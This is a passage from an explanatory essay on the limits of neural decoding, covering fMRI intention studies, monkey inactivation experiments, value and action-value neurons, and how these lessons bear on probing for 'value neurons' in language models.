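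Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The best location, in the anterior medial prefrontal cortex (behind the middle of the forehead), gave 71%. One person's score means little, since random guessing would get at least 11 of 16 patterns right about one time in ten. But the average over eight people would be this far above 50% only about once in a thousand times if the region carried no information. The 71% probably overstates the method's accuracy somewhat, because it is the highest of many noisy figures. Each pattern was also estimated from about 16 trials, so 71% is not the accuracy for reading a single secret choice.

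The region's overall activity was the same for both tasks, which counts against the idea that the classifier was detecting how hard the participant was preparing. Once the calculation began, activity in this region no longer distinguished the tasks, but activity in a region further back did. Haynes and colleagues concluded that the front region encodes the intention while a person holds it, and the region further back encodes the task while they carry it out. An above-chance score shows only that something differed systematically between the two conditions, which could be the intention or anything that tends to accompany it.

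### Predicting a button press

*Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon et al., 2008) looked for signs of a choice before the person was aware of making it. Participants watched a stream of letters that changed every half second. When they felt the urge to press a button, they chose left or right, pressed immediately and then reported which letter had been showing when they decided. On average, they pressed 21.6 seconds into the trial, and they reported making 88.6% of their decisions in the last second before the press.

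Activity in two regions predicted the choice in advance: the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, and an area around the precuneus, in the parietal cortex towards the back. The frontopolar signal was present seven seconds before the reported decision. Because the blood response is slow, the researchers estimated that the underlying neural activity occurred up to ten seconds before the decision. Predictions from this region were about 60% accurate, against 50% for guessing. *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI* (Bode, He and colleagues, 2011) repeated the experiment with a more powerful scanner and reached 57%.

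Soon and colleagues concluded that high-level control areas begin to shape a decision long before it enters awareness. A decoding accuracy of 60% doesn't support a stronger claim, because it could result from either a finished decision measured with a lot of noise or a slight leaning towards one button that the person often went on to ignore.

### Could the scanner have picked up the previous choice?

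People are poor at choosing randomly. When they try, they typically switch between two options about 60% of the time, so an observer who knows only the last choice can predict the next one better than chance. *Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes?* (Lages, Boyle and Jaworska, 2013) illustrates this with ten choices between addition and subtraction: S, A, A, A, S, A, S, A, S, S. Each option occurs five times, yet an observer who always predicted a switch would be right on six of the nine choices after the first. With a 50% chance of guessing the first choice correctly, the observer's expected accuracy across all ten is 65%.

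Lages and Jaworska (2012), in *How Predictable are "Spontaneous Decisions" and "Hidden Intentions"?*, had already repeated both experiments without a scanner. They trained a classifier to predict each choice from the one before it. It was 61.6% accurate for left or right presses and 64.1% accurate for the choice to add or subtract. The 61.6% figure comes from only 12 of their 20 participants. They excluded the others for pressing one side too much more often than the other, the same rule Soon and colleagues had used to exclude 24 of 36 people. With 19 of the 20 included, accuracy fell to 55.4%, which was not significantly better than guessing.

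Soon and colleagues had also trained their decoder on equal numbers of left and right presses. Lages and Jaworska object that this does not balance the presses on the preceding trials. If someone presses right more often, a right press is more likely to follow another right press. Activity left over from the last press could then help a classifier predict the next one. They concede that their results are not enough to dismiss the brain-scan findings. The decoder's accuracy rose as the next decision approached, whereas one would expect a leftover signal to fade.

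In their reply, *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices*, Soon, Allefeld and colleagues (2014) accept that each choice in their data was 62–64% predictable from the one before. But if the early signal were a trace of the previous choice, it should predict that choice better than the next one. When they relabelled the recordings with the previous choice and repeated the analysis, they could not decode the previous choice, and accuracy was significantly lower than with the original labels.

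A rough calculation also counts against the trace explanation. Suppose that a decoder identifies the previous choice correctly with probability *a*, and that the previous choice predicts the next with probability *q*. If the decoder has no other information, and its errors have nothing to do with whether the person switches, it predicts the next choice with probability

*aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*).

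With *q* = 0.63, it can reach 60% only if *a* is about 0.88. Soon and colleagues could identify which button a person had pressed only about 75% of the time, even from activity in the motor cortex a few seconds after the press.

So the early signal is probably not a simple leftover from the last press. It could still be a leaning that the last press helped to create, and Soon and colleagues think some causal link between neighbouring trials must exist. Lages and Jaworska suggest that participants may have had shifting intentions to press one button or the other all along, and reported a "decision" only when they decided to press. The signal would then be a real precursor of the choice, but not necessarily an unconscious one. To rule out effects of the previous choice, Lages and colleagues recommend separately analysing the trials that followed each kind of response, much as an experimenter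 studying the mouse should compare only pictures that show it in the same square.

A later study that used a different method gives further reason for doubt. Jeay Bizot (2023) found that the electrical activity that builds up before a movement began at least a second before spontaneous button presses, but a classifier could not predict which option people would choose until very close to the movement. This does not refute the earlier result, because electrical recordings may miss patterns that fMRI detects. It does show that signs of preparation can be detected in the brain before the choice of action can be predicted.

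### Reading goals from parietal implants

Electrodes implanted in the brain can record individual neurons and allow much more accurate decoding. Many researchers who use them want to help people with paralysis, who can often still plan movements because the damage lies between the brain and the muscles. *Cognitive Control Signals for Neural Prosthetics* (Musallam, Corneil and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes two signals that could drive a prosthesis. A goal signal represents what someone intends to do, such as reach for an apple, and a trajectory signal represents the direction the hand should move. In this report's terms, the first is a target and the second is closer to a plan.

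The researchers implanted electrodes in three monkeys, mainly in the parietal reach region, which is active when a monkey plans a reach. To collect training data for the decoder, they flashed a light at one of several places, and the monkey reached for that spot after a delay of 1.2 to 1.8 seconds. They then decoded the target from 900 milliseconds of activity during the delay and put a cursor where the decoder indicated. The monkey earned a reward if this was the right place, and any hand movement during the delay ended the trial. With eight parietal neurons, the decoder chose correctly among four targets 64.4% of the time, against 25% for guessing. In another session with six targets, it was correct 63.6% of the time, against 17% for guessing. The researchers could also decode whether the monkey expected a reward it preferred.

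In *Decoding motor imagery from the posterior parietal cortex of a tetraplegic human*, Aflalo, Kellis and colleagues (2015) recorded neural signals from EGS, a 32-year-old man who had been paralysed in all four limbs for ten years, as he imagined reaching for a target that had disappeared from the screen. Of 124 signals that varied with the target or the direction of movement, 19% encoded only the goal, 54% only the trajectory and 27% both. Using activity from the delay before the imagined reach, a classifier picked the right target out of four more than 90% of the time, with as few as 30 signals. The researchers did this analysis afterwards, pooling recordings from different days and selecting the most informative signals, so a working device would probably be less accurate.

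Both experiments began by showing the target, so the decoder might have been reading a memory of the flash, or attention to that spot, instead of an intention to reach. But Aflalo and colleagues found that decoding worked just as well when a number told EGS where to aim and nothing flashed at the target. Many cells also responded differently to the same target depending on whether he imagined moving his left arm or his right, or actually moved his eyes. One cell became active when he imagined bringing his hand to his mouth, but not to his chin or ear, which attention to a place on a screen cannot easily explain.

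However, activity in movement areas does not always signal an intention to move, because neurons in the motor cortex that are active when people perform an action can also respond when they watch someone else perform it. Brown University's *Brain-computer interface study sheds light on neural activity during observation* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers recorded individual neurons while people watched different kinds of hands perform actions. The neurons responded more strongly to realistic hands than to robotic or abstract ones. A decoder trained only on a person's intended actions might therefore wrongly detect an intention when that person watches a friend pick up a cup.

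### Why a prosthesis needs less than an explanation

A prosthesis needs a signal that reliably indicates what the user wants. The signal doesn't have to be part of how the brain normally produces a reach, because engineers have built the device to move the cursor wherever the decoder indicates. The brain can also adapt to the device. Two of the monkeys in the study by Musallam and colleagues improved over several weeks, and the information their neurons carried about the target increased more on trials where the decoder placed the cursor than on trials where the monkey reached. This helps the prosthesis, but some of the signal may have developed through using the device, and so may not show how monkeys ordinarily choose where to reach.

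To claim that a brain region produces a choice, researchers need evidence of what happens when they change its activity, because activity can precede a choice without causing it. In *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding*, Glaser, Benjamin and colleagues (2020) give the example of the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch and body position. It could hold information about a movement before the movement begins because the motor cortex has sent it a copy of the command. The same caution applies to the frontopolar signal, which Soon and colleagues recorded but did not alter.

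### Choices from a fixed menu

In all of these decoding experiments, the researchers listed the possible answers in advance. The people in the scanner chose between adding and subtracting, or between left and right, while the experimenters told the monkeys and EGS which target to aim for on each trial. More recent experiments have longer lists but the same structure. In *Hierarchical and Context-Dependent Encoding of Actions* (2025), a cue told two paralysed participants which of twelve actions to intend: lifting, sliding or rotating, with either hand, in either of two directions.

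None of the experiments was designed to detect a standing objective. The people in the scanner presumably wanted to follow the instructions on every trial, whether they were adding or subtracting, and the monkeys wanted the reward whichever target lit up. To detect a standing objective, as with the mouse, researchers would have to compare people with different objectives, or one person before and after their objective changed. Those recordings would also differ in many other ways, and the classifier could use any of those differences instead.

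## Brain signals that can be decoded but are not needed for the decision

Neuroscientists cannot tell from a scan alone whether the activity they decode helps to produce a choice. In monkeys, they can test this by silencing a small patch of brain with a drug and checking whether decisions get worse. The best-known test case is the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region towards the back of the brain that is active when a monkey plans an eye movement. In the standard task, a monkey watches a cloud of dots, judges which way most of them are drifting and answers by looking at one of two targets. While it watches, many LIP neurons fire faster and faster if the evidence favours the target they respond to. Their firing rate climbs more steeply when the motion is stronger, as if LIP were adding up the evidence.

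### Silencing LIP

Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, tested whether monkeys need this activity to make the decision. Two monkeys watched a patch of 19 small striped elements for about a second. Some elements drifted in one direction while the rest flickered, and the monkeys then reported the direction by looking at one of two targets. The researchers recorded from LIP and from the middle temporal area (MT), an earlier visual area whose neurons respond to motion in particular directions.

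The researchers measured how well each neuron's activity predicted the monkey's choice when the picture stayed exactly the same. This measure, called choice probability, is the AUC of a one-neuron probe, so guessing would give 0.5. The average was 0.70 in LIP and 0.54 in MT. This comparison somewhat overstates LIP's advantage, because the researchers counted MT's spikes during the motion but LIP's shortly before the eye movement, when the monkey may already have decided.

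The researchers then infused muscimol, a drug that stops nearby neurons from firing, at the places where they had found the most neurons of the expected kind. Electrodes a millimetre away confirmed that the neurons had gone quiet, and the researchers estimated that the silence extended about 2.5 millimetres in every direction. To measure the effect, they fitted the monkeys' choices with the curve

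P(choose the target on the affected side) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(x − α))),

where x is the strength of motion towards that target, β is the monkey's sensitivity to motion and α is its bias towards one target.

Silencing MT reduced sensitivity by 68.5%. Performance recovered when the researchers moved the stimulus to a part of the screen that the silenced neurons did not cover, so the drug had not simply made the monkeys drowsy. Silencing LIP reduced sensitivity by 3.7% over 21 sessions, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and did not shift the bias. Based on the reported statistics, the data are also compatible with a true loss of up to about 9%, but not with one close to the loss from silencing MT.

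A second task confirmed that the drug did work in LIP. In this task, the monkeys were rewarded for looking at either of two remembered targets. With LIP silenced, they chose the target on the affected side about 9 percentage points less often, and their eye movements to that side were less accurate. Katz and colleagues concluded that LIP's decision signal does not appear to be critical for computing the decision. The signal might be feedback from the part of the brain that does compute the decision, or a product of the monkeys' long training.

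### Later studies that found deficits

In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) suspected that earlier experiments had silenced too little of LIP and that other neurons had made up for the loss. They mapped the neurons that kept firing while a monkey waited to move its eyes, then silenced about one and a half times as much tissue as Katz and colleagues had. Two monkeys judged moving dots and two judged which of two flashes came first. In the first 100 trials, all four chose the target on the affected side less often than before. In sessions with a clear bias, they initially got about 60% of trials right when the correct target was on the affected side and 80–100% when it was on the other side.

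The bias then faded over a few hundred trials and had almost gone by the 500th, although the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the bias also shrank from one session to the next. Two of the monkeys took a simpler test at the end and still strongly preferred a treat on the unaffected side, so they had recovered only on the task they were practising.

This kind of compensation does not fully explain the earlier null result, because Katz and colleagues looked for it and found no sign of recovery within or across sessions. In 13 sessions, they also tested the monkeys while infusing the drug. The amount of silenced tissue may matter more. Jeurissen and colleagues also suggest that the conspicuous moving elements in the earlier display gave the monkeys less reason to add up evidence over time. Katz and colleagues found no deficit with the traditional dots either,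 but they used those dots in only two sessions.

A third group proposed that LIP matters more for interpreting the image than for choosing where to look. The University of Chicago's *Area of brain associated with spatial awareness is crucial to decision making* describes an experiment by Yang Zhou and David Freedman in which monkeys looked at a green spot for one direction of motion and a red spot for the opposite direction. Silencing LIP impaired their decisions until the drug wore off. According to Freedman, the 2016 experiment tested only LIP's role in choosing where to look. But Jeurissen and colleagues showed their dots on the unaffected side of the screen and still found a bias, so interpreting the image is unlikely to be LIP's only contribution.

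The brain can compensate for suppressed neurons, which can hide the role even of an area that monkeys clearly rely on. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018) used light to suppress small clusters of MT neurons that preferred the same direction. The monkeys chose that direction less often, but the effect weakened during each session. When the motion and the suppression lasted longer than 350 milliseconds, choices were largely unaffected. An experimenter who used only long trials might have concluded that these neurons contributed nothing to the decision.

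If recordings confirm that the neurons were silenced and the test could have detected a modest deficit, a null result supports the claim that the animal can make this decision without them. It cannot show that the neurons play no part when they are working, because other neurons may do the same job in parallel or take it over. Jeurissen and colleagues put it as "causation does not imply necessity". A deficit is also ambiguous, since silencing one area can disrupt others that depend on it. Katz and colleagues raised a similar objection to an older experiment in which electrical stimulation of LIP had slightly biased monkeys' choices, because the current may also have activated connected areas.

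### A by-product in an area that matters

The LIP dispute is about whether a whole area contributes to a decision. But an area that contributes can also contain signals that predict the choice for some other reason. Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, studied this in MT and V4, a visual area involved in recognising shapes. They recorded local field potentials, slow electrical signals that come from many cells at once and partly reflect an area's input. Muscimol stops the local neurons from firing but leaves some of these signals in place.

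Silencing either area made the monkeys worse at that area's task, which confirmed that both areas matter. Before silencing, signals at 70–150 cycles per second predicted choices slightly better than chance, with a choice probability of 0.521. After silencing, this fell to 0.501 on trials of matched difficulty. Signals at 30–70 cycles per second went from 0.526 to 0.521, a change well within the noise. The silenced neurons could not have been passing on the information in these slower signals, so the signals must have predicted choices through some other link, such as shared input. The effects are tiny, and the same input might still influence choices through these neurons when they are active. But a decoder trained on the slower signals would work about equally well whether or not the area was sending anything to the rest of the brain.

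### The decoder's dictum

Such results undermine what Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call the "decoder's dictum". According to the dictum, if someone can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. By "represents" they mean that the pattern carries the information and that this is why it has its effects within the brain. They argue that the dictum is false and show from published reviews and experiments that many neuroscientists have relied on it.

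The best argument for the dictum relies on linear classifiers being simple. A linear classifier takes a weighted sum of its inputs, and a single neuron can do roughly the same. If such a classifier can extract the information, a neuron further along presumably could too. Neuroscientists who reason this way already distrust more powerful classifiers, which may do processing that the brain does not.

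Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are also "greedy", meaning that they use any difference between the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. Their main example is the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to receive most visual information. Classifiers can decode the tilt of a set of stripes from an fMRI scan of V1. Neurons that prefer similar tilts sit together in columns, but the columns are too narrow for a scanner to resolve clearly. The classifier may instead use slight imbalances in how voxels sample the columns, broader trends across the map of the visual field, or responses to the edges of the picture. V1 does represent tilt, so the dictum's conclusion is correct here, but the classifier may be using differences that the brain does not use.

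Choosing the region with the highest decoding accuracy is not a reliable way to find where the brain represents something. Most MT neurons respond selectively to the direction of motion, while fewer than half of V1 neurons do. Yet in one scanning study that Ritchie and colleagues cite, a classifier identified motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and 65% from MT. Classifiers can also miss information that is present. In monkeys, fMRI classifiers failed to identify individual faces from an area where recordings from single neurons showed that the information was there.

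The argument shows that decoding is not strong evidence by itself. Decoding is still a good way to find candidates, and Ritchie and colleagues accept that it can support a claim about representation alongside other evidence.

### Information for the experimenter and for the brain

de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, trace the problem to a neglected part of information theory. In Claude Shannon's account of communication, a signal travels from a transmitter to a receiver, and what it conveys depends on how the receiver decodes it. Take a thermostat connected to a heater by a wire. If the heater runs whenever current flows, someone measuring the current knows whether the heater is on. If each pulse of current switches the heater to its opposite state, the same measurement is useless without knowing which state the heater was in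 before.

Decoding a brain scan with a classifier shows that an experimenter can extract the information. An explanation of how the brain works has to show that another part of the brain can use it, and that part may not have access to the same patterns. A classifier can combine voxels from the whole of V1, whereas a neuron in V2, the next visual area, receives input from only a small part of it. Researchers can also reconstruct a map of the visual field from V1 activity in DF, a patient with a brain injury, but DF is severely impaired at judging where objects are in relation to one another. DF's brain apparently cannot use the map for that judgement.

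Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007) tested which decodable patterns people were using. Participants sorted objects into three shape categories while in a scanner. Classifiers could identify the category from early visual areas and from the lateral occipital cortex, a later area involved in recognising objects. But Ritchie and colleagues report that only in the later area was the category decodable on correct trials and not on incorrect ones. de-Wit and colleagues add that when participants made a mistake, the classifier for this area often made the same one. The errors of the classifier for early visual areas did not match the participants' errors.

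This is better evidence of use than accuracy alone, but it is still a correlation. The early areas must also matter, since they supply the later area with most of its information about the picture. Their activity may need several more steps of processing before it affects the answer, and errors in those steps would not show up in the early patterns.

### Other ways to misread a decoder

Accurate decoding can give a false idea of what a brain area is for, even when the brain uses the decoded activity. Glaser and colleagues point out that a powerful decoder might classify images from recordings of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The retina carries this information because everything a person sees passes through it, but recognising objects is not its main purpose, and the decoder would be doing much of the recognition. The timing of a signal is an equally poor guide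 to an area's function, as in the earlier example of a motor command copied to a touch area.

Sometimes the classifier detects a different variable from the intended one. *Task-related hemodynamic responses in human early visual cortex* describes fMRI responses that followed the timing of a task even in the half of V1 that corresponded to the empty side of the screen. The responses also varied with task difficulty and with how well people performed. A classifier meant to distinguish two intentions could instead be distinguishing a hard task from an easy one. Differences in reaction time can cause the same problem, because fMRI blurs activity over several seconds, so a slower response can produce a larger signal.

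A classifier that seems to decode which operation a person is performing may only be detecting its difficulty, and averaging brain activity across people may not reveal this. Suppose Anna finds addition harder than subtraction, Ben finds the reverse, and a voxel's activity is 1 unit higher during whichever task is harder. Averaged over the two people, its activity is the same for both tasks. But classifiers trained separately on each person will have high average accuracy, because high activity indicates addition for Anna and subtraction for Ben. They will do well even though the voxel carries no information about the operation beyond its difficulty. Researchers can guard against this by comparing only trials of equal difficulty and similar reaction time.

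A classifier's weights invite another mistake, which is to treat them as a map of where the signal arises. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain why they are not. Suppose that one sensor picks up a brain signal s plus some noise n, and a second sensor picks up only the noise:

x₁ = s + n,  x₂ = n.

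The best linear decoder computes x₁ − x₂, which equals s. Its weights are 1 and −1, so the second sensor's weight is as large in magnitude as the first's, although the second sensor contains none of the signal. The decoder uses the second sensor only to cancel the noise.

Haufe and colleagues recommend converting the weights w into an activation pattern, which describes how each sensor varies with the decoded signal:

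a = Σw / var(w·x),

where Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances of the sensors. If s and n are independent and each has variance 1, then the rows of Σ are (2, 1) and (1, 1), and a comes out as (1, 0). The second sensor correctly gets zero. A surgeon deciding which tissue to remove would need this kind of map, though the builder of a prosthesis would not.

The same correction applies to a probe on an artificial network, but the correction only shows where information is, not whether the network uses it. In the earlier two-unit network, it gives the pattern (1, 1), so the idle unit looks as important as the one that controls the action.

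### Remedies, and which are easier in an artificial network

Neuroscientists strengthen a decoding result in three main ways: they compare the decoder's behaviour with the subject's trial by trial, perturb the signal, or model what the next brain area receives.

Trial-by-trial comparison can go beyond matching errors. Ritchie and colleagues favour tests based on a psychological model of how people decide. One common model predicts that people respond faster when the evidence is far from the boundary between two categories. Studies of object recognition found that responses were faster when the brain pattern was further from the classifier's boundary. With an artificial agent, researchers can collect millions of these comparisons and choose inputs that separate variables that usually occur together. For the mouse, they could generate pairs of mazes with the same route length but different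 cheese positions. Even so, they cannot rule out an idle copy, because it will match every error the agent makes.

Artificial networks have their biggest advantage over brains in perturbation experiments. Muscimol silences the neurons within a few millimetres for hours, and Katz and colleagues had to compare sessions typically a day apart. In the mouse's network, a researcher can change one activation for a single step, then rerun the identical maze without the change. If the parameters are fixed, the network cannot learn to compensate over hundreds of trials as the monkeys did. Backup pathways within the network can still hide the effect, though. An agent that acts over many steps may also correct a brief disturbance later, much as the monkeys studied by Fetsch and colleagues made good decisions when the motion lasted long enough.

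Modelling the receiver is hard in a brain because nobody knows for certain which aspect of the activity matters: how fast neurons fire, exactly when they fire, or the pattern across many of them. de-Wit and colleagues recommend testing which aspect of one area's activity best predicts activity in the next. They cite monkey recordings suggesting that V1 signals to V4 in fast rhythms and V4 signals back in slower ones.

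In an artificial network, the researcher can inspect the connections directly. If the next layer computes Wh + b from the activations h, then adding a vector v to h changes the result by Wv. When Wv is zero, the change has no effect on that layer, even if a probe can still decode it. Some networks also feed h directly to later layers, so the researcher has to repeat the calculation for every layer that receives h. A nonzero Wv shows only that the change reaches the next layer. Later layers determine whether it alters the agent's choice, so the researcher still has to run the network and see what the agent does.

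## Value signals in brains and in language models

The decoders described so far were designed to predict what a person or monkey was about to do. Neuroscientists have also searched for the value estimates that might produce such choices. They disagree about what they have found, and their arguments are directly relevant to a recent claim that language models contain "value neurons".

In reinforcement learning, the value V of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from that point on, with later rewards weighted down by the discount factor γ. An agent in training can learn values by checking each estimate against the next one. When it moves to a new state and earns a reward r, its *reward prediction error* is

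δ = r + γV(next) − V(now).

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the mouse is in a square with an estimated value of 0.5. If it steps into a square with a value of 0.8 and earns no reward, the error δ is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22, so things are going better than expected. If it steps into a dead end with a value of 0.3, the error is −0.23. Temporal difference (TD) learning changes V(now) by a fraction of the error. With a fraction of 0.1, the good step raises the first square's value from 0.5 to 0.522. Many dopamine neurons behave like δ, firing faster when a reward is better than expected and slower when it is worse.

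### Monkeys choosing between juices

Economic models assume that people compare options on a single scale of value. *Representations of Value in the Brain* points out that if brains work this way, the nervous system should contain abstract representations of value. *Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode economic value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Assad, 2006) reported finding them in this area, which lies just above the eyes. Monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. If a monkey picked one drop of juice A as often as three drops of juice B, then a drop of A was worth three drops of B to that monkey. The researchers could therefore compare a neuron's firing with the juice's value to the monkey, not just with the juice's volume.

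They found three groups of neurons. *Offer value* cells tracked the value of one particular juice on offer, *chosen value* cells tracked the value of whichever juice the monkey picked, and *chosen juice* cells indicated which juice that was. Older recordings had also suggested that neurons track value. In experiments reviewed in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, orbitofrontal neurons responded less to a juice's smell once the animal had drunk its fill of that juice.

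These are correlations, and the brain could use a value signal for something other than choosing. Padoa-Schioppa gave learning, emotion and attention as examples in a Medical Xpress article (2020). Ballesta, Shi and colleagues tested whether the signals affect choices by passing small electric currents through the orbitofrontal cortex while two monkeys chose between juices (*Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, 2020).

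The cells for the two juices are mixed together, so a current excites both groups. To make the current favour one juice, the researchers used a known property of offer value cells. According to *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, these cells adjust to the range of values on offer, so the wider the range, the less their firing changes for each unit of value. Suppose that offers of A run from 0 to 10 units of value, offers of B run from 0 to 2, and both groups of cells fire between 0 and 20 times a second. Two extra spikes a second then correspond to 1 unit of A but only 0.2 units of B, so the current should tilt the monkey's choices towards A.

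As predicted, stimulation at 50 microamps biased choices towards the juice with the wider range across 96 sessions, and the bias was stronger when the ranges differed more. The correlation was modest, at about 0.34 or slightly higher. But in 33 pairs of back-to-back sessions, the researchers kept the electrode in place and changed only the amounts of the same two juices, and the bias tended to move with the ranges. This is good evidence that the brain uses the signal as a value, because the researchers predicted the direction of the effect from what the cells were thought to encode. Currents of 100 microamps or more had cruder effects. When the two offers appeared one after the other, a strong current during one offer biased choices towards the other, and a strong current during the second offer made choices more erratic.

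Experiments that silence the orbitofrontal cortex give conflicting results. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, silenced its middle part in rats and found no effect on choices between goods, as they had already found for the outer part. The silencing worked, because it disrupted the same rats' behaviour in a task where each reward took more effort than the last. But *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* reported that silencing the area disrupted choices between juices, and Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, found that their rats needed it to make economic decisions. Differences in species, task or exact location could explain the disagreement. As in the parietal experiments, an animal may also be able to choose without a signal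 that it normally uses.

### Does choosing require a common currency?

The orbitofrontal cortex and the striatum, a structure deeper in the brain, respond to many kinds of reward. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* lists money, smells, tastes, attractive faces and natural scenes, and describes an experiment in which activity in part of the orbitofrontal cortex tracked the rate at which people traded money for a look at attractive faces. Such findings are the main evidence for a common currency of value in the brain.

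The neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that the data can be explained without assuming that the brain computes value. In economics, an observer infers value from choices. An animal that chooses consistently can be described as maximising value however it makes its choices, much as a bottle cap can be described as having a behavioural objective. The animal might follow rules of thumb, or learn directly which action to take in which situation, without computing how much each option is worth. The activity of many neurons involved would still correlate with value, because value summarises what the animal tends to choose.

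The stimulation experiment is strong evidence that value-like signals play a part in choosing between juices, but much weaker evidence that the brain values all goods on a common scale. Padoa-Schioppa told Medical Xpress that the same circuit probably serves choices between investments, careers and spouses, but an experiment on monkeys choosing between drinks cannot test that.

A signal can also look like value when it reflects something that usually accompanies value. Neurons in LIP, the parietal area in the dispute over moving dots, also fire more when an eye movement will earn a larger reward. Rorie, Gao and colleagues (2010), in *Integration of Sensory and Reward Information during Perceptual Decision-Making*, took it as known that single LIP neurons carry information for value-based decisions. In 2012 Leathers and Olson tested LIP neurons with penalties as well as rewards. If the neurons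 encoded value, they should have fired least for the cue that threatened a large penalty. Instead they fired strongly for both large penalties and large rewards, which suggests that they encoded salience, or how much a cue mattered to the monkey. Earlier experiments that offered only rewards could not have distinguished value from salience, because the two rose together. The two can also coexist, and *Neuronal Response to Reward and Luminance in Macaque LIP During Saccadic Choice* cites evidence that LIP neurons respond both to reward and to how visually conspicuous a target is.

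### How slow drift produces false value neurons

Another criticism concerns the statistics. Many researchers have reported neurons in the striatum that encode *action values*, the reward an animal expects from each available action. A standard way to find them starts from the animal's choices and rewards. After each trial, a model updates the value Q of the action the animal took:

Q ← Q + α(R − Q),

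where R is the reward and α is the learning rate. Researchers then test each neuron for a correlation between its firing and these values across trials. A neuron that correlates significantly with the value of exactly one action counts as an action-value neuron.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, tried this test on simulated neurons. The simulated animal chose between two actions whose chances of reward stayed fixed for a block of trials and then changed. The test identified 42% of the neurons that encoded an action value. It also labelled as action-value neurons 42% of those whose firing rates wandered at random, unrelated to the task, when it should have labelled just under 10%.

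The error arises in four steps.

1. An action's value changes slowly, because it averages over past rewards and the chance of reward stays the same for dozens of trials.

2. The neuron's firing rate also changes slowly. If it is high on one trial, it will probably be high on the next.

3. Over a single session, two slowly changing quantities will often rise and fall together, or in opposition, by accident.

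4. The test assumes that every trial is an independent piece of evidence. It therefore underestimates how large an accidental correlation can be, and declares this one significant.

In a session of 174 trials, the value of pressing the left lever might be low for the first 87 and high for the last 87. A neuron whose firing drifts upwards will be more active in the second half, so a test that treats the trials as independent will find overwhelming evidence that its firing is linked to value. But the session contains only one change in value and one drift, and a drifting neuron is almost bound to be more active in one half than the other.

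Collecting more trials doesn't solve the problem. The correlation needed to pass the test shrinks as the number of trials grows, so the share of false positives should increase among neurons whose activity drifts at random. Real neurons drift enough to cause false positives. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein took recordings from a monkey's motor cortex and an anaesthetised rat's auditory cortex and paired them with action values from unrelated simulations. The test classified 36% of the motor cortex neurons and 23% of the auditory cortex neurons as "action-value neurons".

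Their remedy compares a neuron's activity with action values from other sessions as well as its own. A neuron whose activity merely drifts will correlate with values from other sessions about as often as with those from its own, while a real action-value neuron should correlate best with values from its own session. When they applied this test to recordings from rat basal ganglia, which include the striatum, the share of neurons classified as action-value neurons fell from 32% to 3.6%, with about 2% expected by chance. The stricter test also misses more real action-value neurons. It detected only 29% of simulated ones, so the result leaves open whether the rats have such neurons.

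A second error can occur even without drift. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated an animal that learned a preference between two actions without estimating the value of either. They gave it neurons that encoded this preference, and the standard test classified 38% of them as action-value neurons. The preference depends on how much better one action has been than the other, so it correlates with both calculated values. In noisy data, often one correlation reaches significance and the other falls just short, so the test classifies the neuron as encoding only one value.

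Defenders have replied with stricter analyses. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* (2021) accepts that slow fluctuations make these signals difficult to establish. It analysed recordings from the striatum, frontal cortex and hippocampus using several tests designed to account for the fluctuations, and found more action-value signals than the fluctuations could explain. These signals were mixed with signals for other decision variables.

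Sudden changes are also harder to attribute to drift. *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning* describes monkeys in a task where each first choice usually led to one situation and occasionally to another. A reward after a rare outcome is a reason to switch, since the other choice usually leads there. Value estimates in the caudate, part of the striatum, flipped after rare outcomes. A slow drift would not reverse at just those moments, though a neuron encoding the monkey's preference might.

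### "Value neurons" in a language model

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) applied terms from these experiments to language models. They used "neuron" to mean a single coordinate of the residual stream. They looked for value neurons, which predict whether the model will answer correctly, and dopamine neurons, which track the prediction error as the model generates its answer.

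To find value neurons, they had models solve problems, mostly in mathematics, and gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. They trained a probe with 1,024 hidden units to predict this reward from one layer's activations at every point in the answer. Training minimized TD errors, which are the differences between each prediction and the next, and between the last prediction and the actual reward. They then tested the probe at the end of the question, before the model had written anything.

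The researchers ranked the coordinates by the size of the probe's weights on them and removed the lowest-ranked ones from the probe's input. The probe's AUC barely changed even when only 1% of the coordinates remained. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model used for the later ablations, 1% is about 36 coordinates out of 3,584. The results were similar for models from other families and for coding and instruction-following tasks.

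The pruning shows that a few coordinates are enough for the probe. Xu and colleagues go further and conclude that the information is concentrated there, but the other 99% might also contain it. To find out, they could remove the top 1% and train a new probe on the rest, as Elazar and colleagues did with grammatical information. The small number of coordinates is not surprising. Xu and colleagues point out that the chance of success is a single number, so a network could in principle store it in very little space, and the same is true of any yes-or-no property.

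They next set 1% of the coordinates to zero in one layer at a time and measured the Qwen model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. The table gives averages over layers 2 to 5.

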